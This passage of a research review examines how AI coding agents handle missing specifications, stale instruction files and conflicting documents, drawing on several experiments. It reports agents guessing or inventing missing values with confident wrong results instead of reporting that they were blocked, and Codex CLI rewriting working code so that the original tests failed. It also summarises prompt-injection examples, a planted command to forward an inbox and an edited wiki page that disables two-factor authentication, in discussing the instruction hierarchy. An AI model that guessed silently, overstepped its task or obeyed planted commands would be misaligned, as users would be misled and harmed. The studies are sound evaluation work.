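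Access rules can also hide the specification. A Model Context Protocol server may list only the documents the user is allowed to access, and Atlassian lets administrators turn groups of tools on or off. An agent with access to the chat but not to the finance team's documents may receive a list that looks complete but omits those documents.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested what agents do when a necessary fact isn't available. They built tasks with eight groups of three Python files, where each group depended on one number stored in a separate file. Four tests that the agents couldn't see depended on each number. When the researchers removed some of the numbers, the median run failed exactly four more tests for each one removed. Agents that used many more tokens did not recover more of the missing work.

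In a related test, an agent running Claude Sonnet solved none of 24 tasks when the number it needed was missing. It solved all 24 when the number was in the prompt, even with 128,000 characters of irrelevant text between the number and the instruction that used it. The facts were simple and nothing contradicted them, but the result suggests that including the specification in the context matters more than its position.

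The researchers then removed all eight numbers and recorded whether the agent reported that it could not continue:

| Model and coding agent | Runs | Reported being blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, Claude Code | 8 | 8 |
| Fable, Claude Code | 8 | 6 |
| Sonnet, Claude Code | 8 | 2 |
| Haiku, Claude Code | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-5, Codex CLI | 8 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2, opencode | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 17 |

In three other runs, all with Haiku, the agent created the missing file. The researchers class the remaining 26 as "proceeding", which covers every run that fits neither description. They say that agents guessed values or left placeholders, and that those in Codex CLI and opencode produced a confident wrong result every time. The count alone doesn't establish this account, because it doesn't separate guesses from runs that ended without a useful edit. The researchers also report that agents frequently made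 no edit when every fact was missing.

The opencode result is also doubtful because a fault in the test setup made that agent search the wrong folder in a related experiment, and the researchers excluded it. If the same fault affected these six runs, they should be excluded too, which leaves a total of 17 of 40. The samples are small, but the gap between Opus and Haiku, eight runs against one in the same program, is unlikely to be due to chance. A separate set of 96 runs with Haiku gave a rate of 13.5%, similar to the one in the table.

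An agent is more likely to guess a rounding rule correctly than an arbitrary number. Python's `round` function rounds exact halves to the nearest even number, as the specification requires, while JavaScript's `Math.round` rounds positive halves up. An agent with no guidance might therefore get the fees right in Python and wrong in JavaScript.

The gap in the experiment was also obvious, because a file that the task depended on was missing. In the payment example, the search returns four plausible passages instead. An agent that already has an answer has less reason to stop and report a missing file, so the share of agents that would notice the missing specification is probably lower than 17 in 46.

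## Why do agents follow a written rule that the code contradicts?

Coding agents usually follow a written rule even when all the existing code does the opposite, and some do so after noticing the conflict. When Xu and Wu tested two agents, 90.1% of the agents' choices matched an outdated instruction file. Adding one sentence reversed most of those choices. The proposed cause is that models learn to give instructions priority over tool output, and agents read the code through tools. This probably plays a part, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of other causes. In another study, agents followed a written standard over the code even though they probably read both through tools.

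### Forty projects where the file and the code disagree

Xu and Wu created 40 small projects in Python. Each one had between three and eight working modules, tests that passed and an instruction file, and the agent's task was to add a new feature. The existing code used one convention throughout, but the instruction file prescribed another. For example, the file might tell the agent to report progress with `print()` while every module used Python's logging library. The request for the feature described only what it should do, so the agent had to decide which convention to follow.

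Each feature required four or five such choices, drawn from 16 kinds of convention, including how to store amounts of money and how to signal errors. Each kind appeared in 11 or 12 projects. In about half of them the file prescribed one option, such as `print()`, and in the rest it prescribed the other, such as logging. This roughly cancels out a model's own habits, because a model that simply preferred logging would match the file in some projects and the code in others.

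The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. They worked without supervision, and their file edits went through automatically. Each agent did every project twice with the added sentence and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs. A script classified each choice as matching the file, the code or neither. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the agents' final replies without knowing which runs had the sentence and recorded whether they mentioned a conflict.

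Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices matched the file and 4.2% matched the code. The two agents matched the file at similar rates (86.4% for Claude Code and 93.9% for Codex CLI) but differed in what they told the user. Claude Code named the conflict in 79 of its 80 replies, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs still matched the file. One reply listed four modules that used logging and other conventions, and described these as going "against CLAUDE.md". The agent had read the code and reported the difference, but it treated the code as wrong.

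Codex CLI named the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies. In 20 runs it also rewrote existing code to match AGENTS.md. Xu and Wu counted a run as a rewrite if it removed at least 20 lines from Python files that existed before the run. These rewrites affected 12 of the 40 projects and removed a median of 198 lines from nine files. When the researchers restored and ran each project's original tests after the run, the tests failed in 17 of the 20 rewritten copies. In the kanbanlite project, the agent had replaced an enumeration (a fixed set of named values) with plain text constants, as AGENTS.md prescribed, so the original tests could no longer import the enumeration.

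The experiment deliberately made the file the outdated source, but the paper mentions no commit history or dates that would have shown the agents this. A team that has just decided to move from `print()` to logging would also have code that breaks its written rule, but its new code should follow the file. The experiment therefore measures which source an agent prefers when it has no sign of which one is current, which is probably a common situation.

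Both agents usually followed the file in 14 of the 16 kinds of choice, but Claude Code followed it less than half the time in choices about money and about configuration. Xu and Wu don't explain these exceptions. Perhaps the model rejects rules it has learned to treat as bad practice, such as storing money as floating-point numbers, which can't represent most cent amounts exactly. For each kind of choice, the file gave one rule in some tests and the opposite rule in others, so an agent that followed only the good rule would match the file about half the time.

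### What one added sentence changed

In the other 160 runs, the user's own instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects, contained one extra sentence. It told the agent to follow the existing code's conventions wherever documentation and code disagree, and to list every inconsistency in its final reply.

| | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex CLI, without | Codex CLI, with |
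|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Replies that named a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Across both agents, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, a difference of 87.2 percentage points (95% interval 83.6 to 90.9). The share of runs that passed all tests rose from 89.4% to 100%, entirely because Codex CLI stopped rewriting code. Runs with the sentence were also slightly faster and used slightly fewer tool calls.

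Without the sentence, most of Claude Code's choices went against the rest of the code. It passed every test both with and without the sentence, so the tests evidently didn't depend on which convention the new code used.

The sentence combines two instructions, one to follow the code and one to report inconsistencies, and Xu and Wu didn't test them separately. For Claude Code, the instruction to report can't explain much of the change, because the agent was already reporting conflicts and following the file anyway. It may have mattered more for Codex CLI, since an agent has to look for inconsistencies before it can list them.

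The file was the outdated source in all 40 projects, so the 91.4% doesn't measure how well the sentence works when the code is what needs to change.

### A written standard against working code

Mohammadi and colleagues found the same preference two months earlier in a different set-up. They gave agents a workspace containing an engineering standard, STYLE.md, with ten rules, and working modules that showed how the existing code handled the same ten matters. The code contradicted four of the rules in some trials and all ten in others. One rule covered how to round money and another covered where a fee rate comes from, so the workload is fairly close to the payment example.

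A script gave the agent small programming tasks and released each one only after the agent had written the code for the last. Each task needed different arithmetic. Together, these measures kept the agent from reading all the tasks in advance and completing them with a single template, as agents had done in the team's earlier designs.

In all 39 trials run by Mohammadi and colleagues, the agents followed the written standard on every decision where it conflicted with the code. The trials covered three models in one coding agent and a second agent with a different design. The result was the same with four contradictions as with ten, and it didn't change as the tasks went on. No agent edited the standard or the existing code to remove the conflict. With 39 trials, the 95% interval for the true rate extends down to 91%. The researchers had not planned this comparison when they set out their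 predictions.

In some trials the standard described good practice, so an agent that ignored it and wrote good code would have seemed to obey it. The researchers therefore ran other trials in which the standard prescribed the worse practice and the code showed the better one. The agents still followed the standard. They divided money into floating-point amounts, created timestamps without a time zone and read fields from incoming data without handling missing ones.

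A further experiment measured what a wrong standard costs compared with having none. Each condition had ten trials of twelve tasks:

| What the agent had | Decisions scored | Written in the better form |
|---|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 1,125 | 100% |
| No standard, only code that showed the convention | 1,065 | 33% |
| A standard that prescribed the worse form | 1,195 | 0% |

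Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it. That holds for a file like theirs, whose standard was wrong on every decision they scored. Most real instruction files are probably far more accurate, because Treude and Baltes found few stale references. Deleting a whole file also removes its correct rules, and in Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment a correct rule raised the share of good decisions from 33% to 100%.

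If a share *w* of the rules in a file is wrong and agents follow every rule, they make the better choice in a share 1 − *w* of decisions, compared with 0.33 without the file. By this rough calculation, the file helps as long as fewer than about two thirds of its rules are wrong. The calculation counts all mistakes equally, though, and one wrong rule about rounding fees could easily do more harm than ten correct rules about naming functions do good. Deleting or correcting the wrong line is better than keeping the file unchanged or removing it, if someone knows which line is wrong.

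Existing code was a weak guide even when no document competed with it. In that condition the code showed the better form, but the agents used it in only 33% of their decisions. Xu and Wu had no comparable runs without an instruction file, so it's unclear how often their agents would have copied the code without one. Some of what looks like a rule overriding the code may be agents not picking up conventions from code unless something tells them to, as the added sentence does.

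### How models learn to rank what they read

Xu and Wu trace the behaviour to three causes, each reasonable on its own. One is the wording of instruction files. "Use `print()` for progress messages" is phrased as a command, but it describes the code as it was when someone wrote the line. When the code changes, the description becomes false, but the line still reads as a command. Other lines are real rules, such as "run the tests before you commit", which no change to the logging code would make false.

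The way the software delivers the text also matters. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a user message directly after the system prompt, with an introduction that includes "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior and you MUST follow them exactly as written." This is much stronger than Anthropic's description of the file as context, though both can be accurate because the introduction does not force the model to comply. Codex CLI also uses a user message but has no such introduction, and it followed the file even more often than Claude Code did, so the emphatic wording is not necessary for the effect. By contrast, the agent receives the existing code only when it opens a file, as tool output.

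The rest of the explanation is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) as a defence against prompt injection. In their example, a user asks an email assistant to read the latest message, which contains an order to ignore previous instructions and forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The assistant obeys. They argued that this happens because models give text from a stranger the same priority as text from the application's developer. Their remedy was to train models to rank system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own earlier output, and tool output last.

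The training teaches a model to follow lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with higher-ranked ones. For example, if a developer sets up an assistant to sell cars and the user asks it to reply in Spanish, the model should do both. To teach this, Wallace and colleagues split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

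"The Instruction Hierarchy" assumes that any instruction in tool output conflicts with what the user wants. Another model planted commands in web search results, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained to give the answer it would have given without them. The trained model resisted attacks better, including some kinds missing from the training data, but it also sometimes refused harmless requests.

OpenAI has continued this work with newer models in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training dataset that teaches models to prioritise system, developer, user and tool instructions in that order when they conflict. Training GPT-5-Mini on it raised the model's average score for following this order across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%, and reduced the share of unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%. The ranking therefore protects users from real attacks, and a model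 that gave a command in a source file the same weight as its user's request would be easier to hijack.

### Does the ranking explain the result?

The training that these papers describe concerns commands, and working code mostly contains no commands to the agent. It only shows what earlier programmers did. In another example from Wallace and colleagues, a user asks whether a basketball team won, and the search results contain both a malicious command and the final score. The model should ignore the command but report the score. The training is therefore meant to keep models using the information in tool output, and a module that uses logging is also information. Training a model to ignore planted commands might make it discount examples in code as well, but that would be a side effect, and the paper doesn't test for it.

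Later training sets seem to have the same focus. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) summarises several, including the set by Guo and colleagues, and describes only conflicts between instructions. None of these sets makes a model choose between an instruction and the pattern of existing code.

OpenAI's published rules for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025), are also more flexible than a strict ranking. They give tool output no authority by default but make an exception for coding. When a user asks for a feature, the model should normally follow the instructions in the project's AGENTS and README files and in relevant code comments, because the user has implicitly delegated authority to them. By this standard, a comment such as "use the logger here" could count as an instruction, while the surrounding code that uses the logger would still be only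 information.

The same document excludes any instruction that the model suspects is mistaken. If the model is unsure and has to guess, it should "loudly call out the assumption and uncertainty in the final answer". OpenAI's Codex CLI mostly didn't do this, while Anthropic's Claude Code came closer.

However, the rules can't show how GPT-6 Sol learned to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Model Spec is partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of current models, and training can produce behaviour that differs from it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) also record an August 2026 revision that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The link is even weaker for Claude, because the training documents that Xu and Wu cite all come from OpenAI.

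The effect of the added sentence is weaker evidence for rank as the cause than it first appears. Xu and Wu argue that if rank is the cause, agents should follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and the added sentence should reverse the outcome. Both happened, but both would also be expected if agents followed the clearest written statement of what to do, however it reached them. The added sentence changes which source has stated precedence without changing how either source reaches the agent.

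Rank alone can't explain why the agents followed the sentence instead of the project's own rules either. Both agents put the user's file and the project's file in the same message, so the files have the same rank. The user's file comes first, and under OpenAI's Model Spec a later instruction overrides an earlier one of equal authority, which would favour the project's file. The agents probably followed the sentence because it covers what to do when documentation and code disagree, while "use `print()`" doesn't.

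The two exceptions for Claude Code support the same conclusion. It followed a rule about money and a rule about logging at very different rates, even though both were in the same file and had the same rank. The content of a rule must therefore also affect whether Claude Code follows it.

Xu and Wu also cite an earlier finding that coding agents follow rules in project files over rules in tool descriptions. The comparison is useful because both are written rules, but a tool description is part of the agent's set-up, not the output of a tool. In OpenAI's scheme, it arrives in a system or developer message, which outranks the user message that contains AGENTS.md. If OpenAI's models strictly followed this ranking, they would put rules in tool descriptions ahead of those in AGENTS.md.

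### How STYLE.md reached the agents

The strongest reason to doubt that the delivery route explains everything comes from the study by Mohammadi and colleagues. Their standard was in STYLE.md, which Claude Code and Codex CLI don't load automatically. According to an appendix, the team had to rerun the condition without a standard because every task in the first version still told the agent to reread the missing file. This implies that in the other conditions the agent opened STYLE.md itself, just as it opened the code.

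This is an inference, because the paper doesn't print the full prompt and the appendix covers the comparison with no standard, not the 39 trials. If it is correct, agents followed the standard every time even though both it and the code arrived as tool output. In that case, the standard had no advantage in how it arrived, and Xu and Wu's explanation of why agents followed it can't be complete.

A broader version of the explanation could still hold, in which agents follow whatever text the user has told them to obey, and loading a file as an instruction is only one way to convey that. Under this explanation, telling the agent to reread STYLE.md gave the file some of the task's authority, a kind of delegation that OpenAI's Model Spec allows.

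Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the agents followed the standard because of its authority, its form or the order in which they read the sources. Form is a plausible reason. An agent can apply "Store timestamps with a time zone" directly to the next function, whereas an agent that reads three old modules has to notice the pattern and decide that it was deliberate. An agent might also reason that a written standard describes what the team wants from now on, while old code may just not have been updated yet. Human programmers make the same assumption, and they are often right.

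The effect of reading order is harder to assess because neither study varied it deliberately. In the experiment by Xu and Wu, the instruction file was always in the context before the agent opened any code. In the other study, an agent that reread the standard for each new task would often have seen it after some of the code. Agents followed the written rule over the code in both studies, which suggests that they don't have to read the rule first.

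A direct test would keep the project, the feature request and the wording of the rule the same, but move the rule from AGENTS.md to an ordinary file such as `docs/conventions.md`. The agent would have to find and open this file without being told to, and the researchers would count only the runs in which it did. If agents follow the rule because it reaches them through AGENTS.md, far fewer than 90% of choices should match it in this test. If the share stays about the same, the wording of the rule or the agent's assumptions about what the team wants are better explanations.

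### Wiki pages and chat messages

A wiki page that an agent finds through a search ranks no higher than the code, since both are tool output. The instruction hierarchy therefore gives no reason to expect the agent to follow the page instead of the code. In the payment example, the agent might find the old wiki page that says to round exact halves up, while the existing functions round them to the even cent. The 90.1% figure was measured for instruction files, so it does not estimate how often the agent would follow that page.

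If a colleague copies the wiki's rule into CLAUDE.md, however, the same words reach the model as an instruction, which is the position that Xu and Wu tested. The chat message that became "Always round fees up" in an instruction file gained authority in the same way, even though nobody ever approved it.

Telling the agent to follow a particular page may have a similar effect. OpenAI's Model Spec includes a case in which a user asks the model to carry out the procedures on an internal wiki page. An attacker has edited the page to include steps that turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrator access. The model should notice that these steps contradict normal security practice and ask the user before doing anything. An outdated rounding rule gives the model much less reason to ask, because rounding halves up is a common and accepted method.

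STYLE.md is the closest comparison to a page that the agent merely comes across, and it suggests that an agent can follow a document over the code even when the document isn't loaded as an instruction. But STYLE.md was a written engineering standard, and the tasks apparently included an instruction to read it. Neither is true of a chat message in a list of search results, though a message such as "just round up for now" is at least as direct an order as anything in a style guide.

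## When two documents disagree, which one does the model follow?

Several features affect which document a model follows. In experiments, models tended to follow the text that best matched the question, the claim that appeared more often and the source that sounded official. Outdated text misled them even when dates were shown, and the order of the texts had opposite effects on different models. Most of this evidence comes from question answering with older or smaller models. None of the studies tested a conflict between a chat thread and a specification in a coding task, so applying the results to coding agents requires some inference.

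The instruction hierarchy cannot resolve a conflict between a wiki page and a specification that the agent finds through the same search, because both have the same rank.

### Matching the question

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models pairs of web paragraphs that answered a yes-or-no question in opposite ways, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. The models included GPT-4, Claude Instant and LLaMA-2 Chat, so the results describe an older generation of models. The researchers instructed each model to use only the supplied text. They paired each paragraph with at least five opposing ones and showed the models each pair in both orders. They then calculated each paragraph's win rate, the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

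Paragraphs whose vectors were closer to the question's won more often with every model except GPT-4. Readability and range of vocabulary made no difference.

The researchers also edited paragraphs to see what would change the outcome. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a neutral tone had no effect or lowered the win rate. The win rate rose substantially when they added an opening line that contained no evidence, only the words "The following text is about the question" followed by the question itself.

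A similarity search selects the passages closest to the question, and the model may then favour the closest of those, so closeness may affect the answer twice. The exception for GPT-4 suggests that stronger models do this less, but one exception is weak evidence of a trend.

Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing each paragraph was on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings had little to do with which paragraphs the models followed. If a team asks its agent which document is more trustworthy, the answer may not predict which one the agent will follow.

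### Dates that the model can see

The paragraphs in that study had no publication dates. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on dated passages. It used questions about facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, so each question had a current answer and an outdated one. The prompt included the current date, the time each passage was last modified, and an instruction to prioritise the most current information. The test used 10,000 questions and three open models that are weak by today's standards.

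The table compares two conditions with three passages each. In both, one passage contained the current answer. In one condition, the other two passages covered a similar subject but didn't answer the question. In the other condition, one passage was of that kind and one was outdated.

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
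|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 67% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

In the remaining cases the model said it was unsure. Adding one outdated passage led to three to five times as many wrong answers, even though the model also had the right answer, the dates and an instruction to use those dates. Every prompt included the dates, so the comparison can't show how much worse the models would have done without them.

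The effect of passage order differed between models. When the prompt contained only the current passage and the outdated one, Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly 90% of the time with the current passage first and 75% with it last. Qwen 2.5 7B did better with the current passage last (70%) than first (42%). A search tool that always lists the newest result first would have raised Llama's accuracy but sharply lowered Qwen's.

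Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether the models could tell which passage was current. When Llama 3.1 70B classified both passages correctly, 4% of its answers were wrong, compared with 73% when it misjudged both. When it classified only the outdated passage correctly, 36% were wrong. Some facts may be harder both to date and to answer, so these figures don't prove that better recognition would prevent the errors. The errors it made after recognising the outdated passage resemble Claude Code's behaviour with outdated instruction files, where it usually named the conflict and then followed the file anyway.

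Giving newer documents a higher score in the search itself kept many outdated documents out of the results, but also some current ones. The share of questions with an outdated document in the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, while the share with a current one fell from 87% to 70%.

The models often gave confident wrong answers when a search returned only outdated passages, and were more likely to answer "I don't know" when it returned neither the outdated nor the current passage. This suggests that an agent with several plausible passages about rounding is less likely to report that the specification is missing than one with none.

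The outdated passages were earlier versions of the same Wikipedia articles, so they closely resembled the current ones. Old and new versions of a company's specification may be just as similar, but a chat message and a specification are not, so the results may apply less well to conflicts between those two.

### Who said it, and how often

A text's source can also influence the model if the source's name is in the context. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on conflicting information attributed to invented sources, so that the reputations of real sources couldn't affect the results. The models preferred information backed by an institution, such as a government or a newspaper, to information from individuals and social media. Simply repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse that preference.

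Schuster also proposes a correction that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences. Repetition therefore looks like a separate influence that developers can weaken without removing all sensitivity to the source.

This matters in software projects, where several copies of one wiki page can look like independent sources.

The preference for institutions may offer less protection against outdated company documents than against informal messages. A model might give a chat message less weight than a specification because the message looks like information from an individual. But a company wiki that is two years out of date probably looks as official as the specification. This is an inference, because the experiment compared types of public source, not types of company document.

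### Wrong comments beside correct code

The models in the studies so far couldn't check the claims themselves, but a model reading code sometimes can, because a comment is directly above the code it describes.

In *Testing the Effect of Code Documentation on Large Language Model Code Understanding*, Macke and Doyle (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write unit tests for 164 short, correct functions. A test states what a function should return for a given input, so a passing test means the model predicted the result correctly. Both models are old, so these results also may not apply to current models.

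| What the model saw | GPT-3.5, tests that passed | GPT-4, tests that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Code without comments | 44.7% | 78.5% |
| Code with a comment from a different function | 22.1% | 68.1% |
| Code without comments, with variables and functions renamed after animals | 40.6% | 76.6% |

Correct comments didn't significantly change the models' pass rate compared with no comments, though the resulting tests exercised more of the code. Wrong comments were worse than no comments and did more damage than meaningless names, even though the models had the whole function to read.

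The wrong comments in this experiment described entirely different functions, whereas a stale comment usually describes an earlier version of the same function. The experiment doesn't show whether stale comments are less harmful, because most of their content is still true, or more harmful, because nothing about them looks out of place.

Correct documentation can still help a model. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) tested documentation generated to describe a function accurately and completely. A model predicted the function's output with 12.8 to 24.5% higher accuracy using this documentation than with human-written documentation or documentation from a simpler generator. Ordinary comments may often leave out too much to help with such predictions.

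### New documentation against old training

A model's training data can also be outdated. If a library changes after that data ends, the model has learned the old interface, and correct documentation has to override what it learned.

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 changes that popular Python libraries made after December 2023. They chose 11 models with training data from before that date, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, so the models were unlikely to know the changes already, but they were also old by the time of the study. Each model had to write a short example that used the changed function. In one condition it received only a brief description of the change, and in the other it also received the function's documentation.

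| | Description only | Description and documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that at least partly adopted the change | 74.64% | 92.87% |
| Of those, examples that ran without an error | 42.55% | 66.36% |

The second row leaves out examples that ignored the change. Among all examples, the share that both ran and adopted the change rose from roughly a third to nearly three fifths.

With full documentation, the models rarely ignored the new information, but they often used it incorrectly. The researchers examined the failures that remained after they also told the models to reason step by step and check their own code. In 195 examples, the model hadn't adopted the change, and only about 32 of these (16.4%) used just the old interface. In another 781, the model adopted the change but the code failed to run, most often because of wrong arguments (26.6%).

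Some of those wrong arguments may come from older versions of the functions that the models learned in training. The models did worst with functions that kept their purpose but changed in a detail such as a parameter, and Ashik and colleagues suggest that such small changes conflict most with what a model has learned. But 97 of the 270 changes introduced new functions, which had no older version for the models to have learned. Failures on those functions show only that the models had trouble using unfamiliar documentation.

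Documentation also didn't help every model. On modified functions, nine of the eleven models had a larger share of adopted examples that ran when they received the documentation, but GPT-4o mini's share fell from 77.7% to 70.2% and CodeLlama-13B's fell from 41.9% to 14.3%. Perhaps the documentation led these two to use more parameters, which would have given them more ways to fail.

### Old code in the prompt

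Outdated code in the context can also make a model more likely to use an old interface. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang et al., 2024) studied this with seven models of that period, including GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama. Each model had to continue real functions from public projects, cut off just before a call to a library function that had an old version and a newer replacement. For instance, PyTorch replaced `torch.lstsq` with `torch.linalg.lstsq`.

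The old version appeared in 70 to 90% of relevant completions when the preceding code came from functions that used it, and in 9 to 18% when that code came from functions that used the replacement. Relevant completions are those that called either version, and they made up only 9 to 23% of all completions, depending on the model.

The gap is large, but the old and new calls came from different functions, and the surrounding code differed in many ways. In the paper's illustration, the code before the call checks that PyTorch is at version 1.9.0 or later, which is a good reason to use the replacement. A project that runs an older version may need the old call. The study shows that nearby code predicts whether a model will choose the old or the new call, but it doesn't isolate outdated code as the cause.

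Wang and colleagues didn't put a written rule next to the old code, so they couldn't test whether agents follow a concrete snippet over a general statement in prose. The closest evidence is the STYLE.md experiment, in which agents followed the written standard over working code every time. But the rules in that standard were also quite concrete, so the experiment doesn't settle the question either.

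### Does the agent decide before it reads?

Two Microsoft posts from June 2026 argue that agents tend to follow what they learned in training and that clearer documentation often doesn't change this. Both concern the SharePoint Framework, a toolkit for extending Microsoft SharePoint sites.

Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes an agent that set up a new project with the old project generator instead of the new command-line tool, even when the request explicitly named the new tool. According to the post's paraphrase of its reasoning, the model considered whether a new tool existed, then assumed the name referred to an established one. The user's instruction outranked any documentation, but this didn't help because the model misunderstood the instruction. The post doesn't name the model or report the number of runs.

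Microsoft's *Your agent already has a plan* (2026) claims that an agent forms a plan from its training before it opens any documentation, and then treats a tip that suggests another method as optional. The evidence is a test in which agents had to upgrade a project. Their usual approach was to edit the version numbers in `package.json`, although a real upgrade also changes other files. The documentation recommended a tool that does the whole upgrade.

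With a direct tip that named the tool, one of five runs used it. After Microsoft added a warning that "manually updating package.json alone will result in build failures", all five runs used the tool. If the wording made no difference, a gap this wide would arise by chance about one time in twenty. This suggests that the wording matters, but Microsoft rewrote the page during testing and tested only one task.

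The result supports the advice to state which approach will fail. It doesn't show when the agent made its plan, because the post includes no record of any plan from before the agent read the page. An agent that planned only after reading could also treat a tip as optional and a warning as decisive.

If warnings are this persuasive, outdated warnings could be especially harmful. A note that a method will break the build may keep agents from using that method long after someone has fixed the problem. Microsoft tested only a true warning, so this is a guess.

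### Two wiki copies, a chat message and one clause

In the payment example, a search might return the version 2 wiki page, a copy of it, the chat message and the rounding clause from the version 3 specification. Only the specification gives the right fee for a payment of $1.00. The table shows how each feature might affect the agent's choice.

| Feature | Text it probably favours | What researchers measured | What remains an inference |
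|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the question | Chat or wiki, if the request uses everyday words | Closer web paragraphs won more often, except with GPT-4 (Wan and colleagues) | That current coding agents behave the same way |
| Repetition | Wiki | Repetition reversed a preference for credible sources (Schuster) | That two copies of a page are enough |
| Named source | Specification or wiki, over chat | Models preferred institutions to individuals (Schuster) | That company documents count as institutional |
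| Date | Specification, if the dates are visible | Outdated passages caused errors even with dates shown (Ouyang and colleagues) | How often a current agent would make this error |
| Order | Depends on the model | Two models did better with opposite orders (Ouyang and colleagues) | Which order suits a particular agent |
| Training | Depends on the programming language | Models usually adopted documented changes to libraries (Ashik and colleagues) | That the same holds for a business rule |

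No study measures how these influences combine, so adding up the rows wouldn't predict the outcome. If the passages include their version numbers and the specification is marked as binding, a current agent will probably follow the specification. Even Llama 3.1 70B usually gave the current answer when it had both current and outdated passages. If the search tool strips those labels, the agent sees three passages that recommend rounding up and one that doesn't, and it may well follow the three instead of the specification.

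The three informal passages also don't fully agree with each other. For a payment of $1.70, both wiki copies give the same fee as the specification, and only the chat message, taken literally, gives a different one. A model that favoured the most repeated answer would therefore get the fee right for that payment but wrong for $1.00. An agent that checked its work only on payments like $1.70 would see the wiki and the specification agree and have no reason to look for a conflict.

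## What does an agent do after it follows a stale instruction?

An agent that follows an outdated path usually recovers within a few steps, completes the task and leaves the outdated line in place. Mehtiyev and colleagues found this in 732 runs built around three stale instructions from real projects. The agents fixed the bug in 724 of those runs, so the results alone would not have shown the detours. A wrong business rule is more dangerous than a wrong path because the agent can follow it without getting an error that would prompt it to correct itself.

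### Three outdated lines

One of the lines is the pyflow test command described earlier, which still names the tests' old folder. Another comes from cog, a Python tool for packaging machine-learning models. Its instruction files give `base_predictor.py` as the location of the predictor interface, but the developers moved that code to another file in February 2026. The last comes from aghub, a Rust project. The steps for adding an agent in its instruction file put the new code in a folder that has not existed since March 2026, although a second instruction file in the same repository gives the new location. After the code moved, maintainers edited cog's instruction file 13 times and aghub's four times without correcting these lines.

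The researchers prepared 22 bug-fixing tasks, each with a bug that the project's own tests catch. Most of the bugs were small defects that the researchers had added to the code. Half of the bug reports named the faulty function, and the other half described the problem only broadly ("some agent descriptor behavior is wrong"). Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did every task several times in Claude Code, with the outdated line left as it was, corrected or removed. The prompt contained only the bug report, so the line reached the models only because Claude Code loads instruction files automatically.

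The table shows how many runs used the outdated path, meaning that the agent ran, read or wrote something there.

| Outdated line | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

### When the outdated line mattered

The agents used an outdated path when the task involved the step that the line described. Every pyflow fix ended with running the tests, so the test command came up in nearly every run. Sonnet copied it in full in 35 of its 40 runs.

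In aghub, whether the agent looked in the old folder depended largely on how specific the bug report was. When a broad report pointed it towards the descriptor code, the agent followed the instruction file to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs. When the report named the function and its current module, Haiku usually searched for the function's name and used the old folder in only 4 of 20 runs, but Sonnet still used it in 12 of 20.

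None of the cog tasks required the file that the outdated line named, and the agents found the right file within two calls. This shows that an irrelevant line didn't distract them, even though they were working in the same package, but not that wrong code locations are harmless in general. The study tested only one line of each kind, so any difference between them could come from the kind of instruction or from the project and its tasks.

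The agents rarely said where they had found a path. They used an outdated path in 133 runs, but cited the instruction file before first using the path in only 2 of them. A developer reading the log of one of the other runs would see the agent look in the wrong folder, with no earlier mention that the path came from the instruction file.

The counts depend on a script that detected outdated paths in the logs. The script initially missed relative paths used after the agent had changed folders, and fixing this changed the results for 19 Sonnet runs in the aghub case. The researchers published both the original and corrected results.

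### A test run that tests nothing

The pyflow command can fail without appearing to. The following shortened composite sequence is based on the reported results, and its bug report names the faulty function.

| Call | What the agent does | What comes back | Flagged as an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the file with the faulty function | The code | No |
| 2 | Changes the function | Confirmation of the edit | No |
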